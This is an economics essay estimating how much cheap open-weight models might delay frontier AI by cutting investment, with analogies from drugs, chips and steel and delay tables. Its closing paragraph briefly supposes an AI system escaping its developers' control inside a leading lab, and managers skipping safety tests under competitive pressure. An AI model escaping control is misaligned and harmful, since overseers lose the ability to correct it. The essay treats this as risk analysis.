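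Direct competition reduced patenting, especially at less productive companies. Cheaper materials seemed to increase it, though the effect was often too small for the researchers to be sure. A study that treats the whole clothing industry as equally exposed will mix the two effects, and its result will depend on how many of the companies face direct competition and how many buy cheaper materials. The French result also makes it harder to argue that European companies simply respond better to competition.

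Open-weight models have both effects too. Anthropic is like the jacket makers, while Cursor, which built its own programming model on one of Moonshot's, is more like the embroiderers. Anyone who counts AI patents or new AI products across the whole industry could find that open models encourage innovation, but would learn very little about frontier training from that.

The import studies also don't capture one possible benefit of open models. A frontier company can study an open model's design, but American furniture makers learned nothing from Chinese furniture that they could use in their next product.

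### When companies expect to lose their exclusivity

Drug patents usually last 20 years, so companies know well in advance when other manufacturers will be able to sell cheap copies. Pfizer earned $10.7 billion in 2010 from Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and $2.3 billion in 2013, after copies had gone on sale. Its research spending fell from $9.4 billion to $6.7 billion over the same three years. Pfizer announced large research cuts in February 2011, ten months before the first American copy appeared. It was also selling off other businesses, so Lipitor does not account for the whole reduction, but the timing shows that a company may cut research before it loses any sales.

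In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied how the length of exclusivity affects which drugs companies try to develop. A company usually applies for a patent before it tests a drug on patients, so a long trial uses up years in which it could sell the drug without competition. They give the example of two prostate cancer trials. The trial of a treatment for patients whose cancer had spread took three years, while the trial for patients with an early form took 18 years. If a company had patented both drugs on the day the trials began, it would have had 17 years to sell the first under patent and two years to sell the second.

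Patients with early-stage cancers live longer, so it takes longer to show that a drug extends their lives. Budish and colleagues used a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 to compare 201 groups of patients, sorted by type and stage of cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. There were more than 17,000 trials for cancers that had come back after treatment and about 500 for prevention.

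For leukemia and other blood cancers, regulators often accept blood tests as evidence that a drug works, so trials can be short even if patients live for many years. In those cancers, higher survival did not go with fewer trials, which suggests that early cancers don't get fewer trials just because they are harder to treat. Private funders also avoided long trials more than public funders did. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended on public money or on evidence that could be gathered sooner.

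The study cannot show how much of this comes from patents and how much from impatience, since managers and investors may dislike long projects anyway. Both could affect AI. A company that expects a free copy of each model to appear six months after release has good reason to prefer research that will improve its next model over research that might pay off in five years. Total spending could stay the same even if the more ambitious work disappeared.

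The comparison has an obvious weakness, because drug companies lose selling time to slow testing, while AI companies lose it to fast copying. AI companies can also keep long-term research secret until it works, which is much harder for drug companies because they have to register clinical trials.

### Innovators usually keep very little

William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He compared the profits of American businesses from 1948 to 2001 with productivity growth. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the value at first, and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up.

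Suppose an innovation is worth $100 million a year to society forever. The innovator earns $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that. At an interest rate of 9%, these profits are worth about $26 million today and the whole innovation about $1.2 billion, so the innovator keeps 2.2% of the value.

American companies paid for a great deal of research in those years, so innovation can continue even when companies keep only a small share of the value it creates. This suggests that frontier AI companies don't need to keep most of the value of AI to invest in it. If AGI were worth trillions of dollars a year, even 2% of that would pay for very large training runs.

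But the estimate is an average across innovations that companies pursued, so it leaves out any they dropped because they expected to earn too little. A company also compares its profit with its costs, not with the benefit to society. If profits in the example shrank by 50% a year instead of 20%, they would be worth about $13 million. Research that cost $20 million would be a good investment at the 20% rate but would lose money at the 50% rate, although society would still gain $1.2 billion from it.

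### Which cases resemble AI?

Frontier AI companies face free products that come close to their latest work within months, and none of these industries faced quite the same competition. Linux was free but took about a decade to become good enough for most large servers. Copies of drugs are exact and cheap, but they usually arrive after many years of high prices. Japanese memory makers caught up quickly, but they had to build factories and charge for their chips.

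AI looks worse than all five cases because the lead is short, but better than most of them because demand is growing. Research spending generally followed total revenue more closely than it followed prices, both in the company accounts and in the American import study. Anthropic's revenue was still growing by 47% a quarter after Kimi K3 appeared, so its position is now closer to Seagate's in the 2000s than to Lucent's or Sun's. The comparison would change if growth stopped while prices kept falling, and it works less well for a company that pays for research mostly with investors' money.

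Whether prices recover depends largely on whether competitors can leave the market. Memory makers regained their margins because most of their rivals had gone bankrupt or sold their businesses, and almost no one else could afford a new factory. Chinese AI developers also raised their prices some time after the 2024 price war. Open weights make recovery harder because people can keep using a model after its developer fails, at least until the model falls too far behind newer ones.

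The history of steel suggests that moving upmarket may not protect companies from cheaper competitors for long. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* recounts how small mills with cheap equipment began in the 1960s by making rebar, the low-grade bars that strengthen concrete. The large steel companies left that business to focus on more profitable products. The small mills then learned to make those too, and one of them, Nucor, became the largest American steelmaker. Anthropic's decision to cut the price of Opus and sell the more expensive Fable above it looks a little like what the large steel companies did. But AI companies can keep adding better models for as long as they can afford to train them, whereas steelmakers had a limited number of higher grades to move into.

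Falling prices do not always lead to low margins. According to the same essay, Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006, yet its operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025. Amazon's costs were falling as well, and its customers would have found it hard to switch providers. According to the essay, switching is probably too easy for AI companies to keep customers this way, because a programmer can change models by editing two lines of code. It is that easy for a simple application, but harder for a business that has built its work around a product such as Claude Code.

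Governments intervened in memory chips, solar panels and telecom equipment, but they mostly paid for factories, exports or purchases. When they funded research, the sums were modest. In 1987 the US government agreed to give Sematech, a research group of American chipmakers, $100 million a year, less than half of what Intel alone was spending on research. Chinese support for solar panels and telecom equipment made those products cheaper and put more pressure on the leading companies. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will step in, but much of their money will help followers catch up.

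## How much delay lower investment would buy

In the industries just described, research spending usually fell by about as much as revenue, or less. To estimate the delay from such a fall, suppose that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, and that companies cut it to half of what they had planned, then keep increasing it at the same rate. Computing power doubles every six months at that rate, so the largest runs would reach each planned level six months late.

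In general, if computing power grows g-fold a year and a cut leaves a fraction r of the planned amount, the delay in years is

ln(1/r) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 30% cut leaves r at 0.7, so at fourfold growth it costs 0.357 / 1.386 = 0.26 years, or about three months.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the actual growth rate at fivefold a year since 2020. When growth is faster, a cut in investment causes a shorter delay, because companies catch up sooner.

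| Cut in computing power | Delay at threefold growth | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 30% | 3.9 months | 3.1 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 75% | 15.1 months | 12 months | 10.3 months |

At fivefold growth, delaying the frontier by a year would take an 80% cut. In the earlier example where open models reduced the big technology companies' spending from $820 billion to $730 billion, the delay would be less than a month if training runs shrank in proportion.

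The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so a delay of 2.7 months amounts to about 3 points. That is less than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Computing power may also fall by less than spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. If every frontier company spent 30% less and rental prices fell back to their old level, the companies would lose only about 9% of their computing power, which would cause a delay of three weeks.

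### When growth itself slows

A one-off cut in investment causes a limited delay because growth then resumes at its old rate. If growth instead drops from fourfold to threefold a year and stays there, the delay keeps getting longer. A 64-fold increase, for example, takes 3.8 years instead of three.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives annual growth in training compute of about 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth Epoch measures directly. The table holds the improvement in chips fixed and varies the growth in spending.

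| Yearly growth in training spending | Yearly growth in computing power | Time to grow 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.2 years |
| Twofold | 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.2 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 10.4 years |

Investors who merely became less enthusiastic each year could therefore delay AI more than a single panic would.

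But growth will probably slow even without open models. Anthropic and OpenAI had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and have been expanding faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer take chips from other users, keeping up fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Companies have also been making their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would become 3.6-fold, and a 64-fold increase would take about eight months longer.

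Lower investment would delay frontier AI only if money were the tightest limit on growth. If chip supply holds growth in computing power to threefold, investors who would have paid for fourfold growth can invest somewhat less without delaying anything. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), Epoch AI judged that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing a construction program that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

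### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from 1.5-fold for the initial stage of training small models to tenfold for the whole process.

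If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while computing power grows fivefold, effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. As long as algorithms keep improving at that pace, a 50% cut in computing power delays progress by only three months, instead of the five it would take to make up the loss through growth in computing power alone.

They may not, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing power, the cut slows it too, and the delay eventually reaches the full five months.

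*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes roughly this assumption. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system succeeds at half the time. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a year's progress takes two years. If companies kept hiring researchers at the usual pace, progress would slow by about 45% instead of 50%.

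Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Each proportional increase in training computing power lengthened the time horizon by about the same proportion, with some leveling off among the largest models. The check covered only two families, and they do not consider it decisive.

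The paper then applies the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can complete them 80% of the time by seven years. These dates may be too late, because the paper predates most of the recent acceleration in AI research. But the results show how a seemingly modest slowdown in spending growth can add years to the wait for AI that can do the hardest tasks.

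Another reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow with spending is that many improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for very small models. A company that trained smaller models would gain less from the same ideas. The true delay is therefore probably closer to five months than to three.

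### AI that helps with research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

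If progress becomes twice as fast without needing more chips, companies make up any shortfall in half the time, so a five-month delay shrinks to two and a half months. But the AI agents that automate research need chips. Spending cuts might delay progress more than they used to, because a company can keep its staff through a bad year but can't run as many agents on fewer chips. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power the agents use.

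Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to speed up on its own, with no additional people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain so far at roughly 9%, though it seems to be rising. Below the 15% threshold, the pace of progress still depends largely on investment. If the gain passes it, a fall in investment could delay an acceleration but probably not prevent one.

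They also describe a financial loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make still better models. The slowdown argument is in effect that open models weaken the link between better models and revenue. If so, the damage would recur with each generation of models, and the table of growth rates would be a better guide than the table of one-off cuts.

However, investors may not have time to react. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic orders its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so on that timeline the chips needed to build superintelligence would already be under contract.

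The commentator Teortaxes has guessed that progress would slow by a low double-digit percentage. If that means 15%, three years of progress would take about six months longer. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, this slowdown corresponds to computing power growing 3.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. After three years, the largest training runs would be about half the size they would otherwise have been.

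That is a big loss of investment, and there is no sign of one in Anthropic's research computing, which grew fivefold after R1. Teortaxes's figure is plausible as a forecast if open models stay close to the frontier and investors lose patience, but it looks too high as an estimate of what has happened so far. Cuts of 10% to 30% seem more plausible, and would cause a delay of between a few weeks and three months.

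### What open models give back

Open models may also reduce this delay by helping frontier companies become more efficient. A company that loses 30% of its computing power would need to become 43% more efficient to make up for the loss, and a 20% efficiency gain would recover about half of the lost time. The 2.5-fold efficiency improvement that Moonshot reports for Kimi K3 would be far more than enough if a leading company could adopt all of it.

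The leading company probably can't gain much by borrowing ideas from open-weight models, because it already has most of them. Mowshowitz quotes a guess by Gavin Leech that only about 10% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from new ideas that Western frontier companies had not already matched. A borrowed idea also helps the leader only until it would have discovered the idea itself.

Followers gain much more. A developer that starts from a strong open model saves the cost of building one and can also use it as a research assistant. A university group with an open model six months behind the frontier has roughly the help that Anthropic's researchers had six months ago, but it lacks the chips to try its ideas at full scale. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that people who download today's open models can use them but can't push them beyond the frontier, contrary to what he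 had once feared.

More competitors near the frontier could also make the leaders hurry. Mowshowitz recalls that after DeepSeek released R1, other companies had to release some of their models and features earlier than planned. Releasing a finished model earlier does little to advance the frontier. Competition would have more effect if companies moved chips from serving customers to training to stay ahead.

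These effects start within weeks of an open release, whereas lost investment takes a year or more to affect data centers. So a release could speed up frontier progress at first and slow it later. Over several years the lost investment probably matters more, because leaders have less to learn from followers than followers have to learn from them.

### Subsidized open weights as a brake

Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who distinguished demand for inference from the return on training, has said that people who want a pause in AI development should consider subsidized open weights. If free models reduce the return on frontier training, a government or rich donor could deliberately reduce it by funding more of them.

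Such a policy would have to keep funding new models as the old ones fell behind. The cost depends on how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls about 60-fold a year. If so, matching a six-month-old frontier model takes about an eighth of the computing power that its developer used. If it falls only threefold a year, matching that model takes almost 60%. Matching the hypothetical $80 billion training run six months later would therefore cost about $10 billion at the faster rate and $46 billion at the slower one, and spending on that scale might be needed twice a year.

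Investors would also have to believe the releases would continue. A ten-year commitment with money set aside would deter them more than a single impressive model, which they could dismiss as a one-off.

The subsidized developer would need to stay behind the frontier deliberately. If it took the lead, the subsidy would fund the progress it was supposed to slow. It would be awkward to tell talented researchers to stay behind, and awkward for politicians to defend the program. The accelerationists who lobbied Dean Ball for a federal data center wanted something superficially similar, but they expected it to speed AI up.

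Even a well-run program would have little effect on Google, which can draw on its advertising income, or on founders betting on AGI. A foreign government might respond by funding its own frontier program. Other countries would then have paid to weaken their own companies.

If the program nevertheless halved the computing power used in frontier training, it would delay frontier AI by about five months. A legal limit on the size of training runs could go further, would cost the public much less, and would not require releasing powerful models. Alexander says that Nvidia, Amazon and even OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open-weight models. A legal limit is at a political disadvantage because it is hard to imagine these companies signing a letter that asked for one.

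The main drawback of using open weights to slow frontier investment is that nobody can undo their release. A closed developer that discovers criminals using its model can block their accounts or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy forever and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Mowshowitz estimated a 10% chance that people would come to regret K3's release, and about a 2% chance that it would be a rather serious mistake. If every release carried the same independent risks and a program published two models a year for three years, there would be a 47% chance of at least one regrettable release and an 11% chance of at least one serious mistake. The real risks would probably rise as the models improved.

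Alexander is less alarmed about the early stages. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and governments then to panic and ban open-weight models. He worries more about biological weapons, but thinks most people who have attempted such attacks were bad at them, and that AI will probably make attackers somewhat more dangerous before it makes them vastly more dangerous.

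If he is right about the ban, cheap open-weight models would stop slowing frontier investment at a bad moment. Frontier companies would regain their pricing power and investors would return, while criminals would keep every model already released. The public would have accepted a permanent risk even though the delay was only temporary.

### A slower frontier with closer followers

Nathan Lambert welcomes a slower frontier because it gives people more time to prepare. But open models also affect how much time people have between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it is available to everyone.

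In the earlier example in which followers do some of their own research, the frontier moves 10 points a year and an open developer stays six months behind. If lower investment slows the frontier to 6 points a year, the gap shrinks to about two months. Suppose a dangerous capability lies 20 points ahead.

| | Fast frontier | Slow frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A closed company reaches it after | 2 years | 3 years and 4 months |
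| Anyone can download it after | 2 years and 6 months | 3 years and 6 months |
| Warning time between the two | 6 months | About 2 months |

A slower frontier helps people who prepare in advance, because it gives them an extra year before criminals get the capability. That might be enough to fix vulnerable software or build defenses against engineered diseases. But people who wait for proof are worse off, since they have two months to act instead of six. Alexander thinks the public usually waits, and he counts on the closed companies' six-month lead for warning.

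The balance is different for the danger of an AI escaping its developers' control, because that could happen inside the leading company before anyone publishes anything. If such a system arrives later, researchers have a better chance of learning how to control it. But a company with a six-month lead can spend two months testing a worrying model and still be ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same tests would use all of it, and its managers would have a strong reason to skip some of them.
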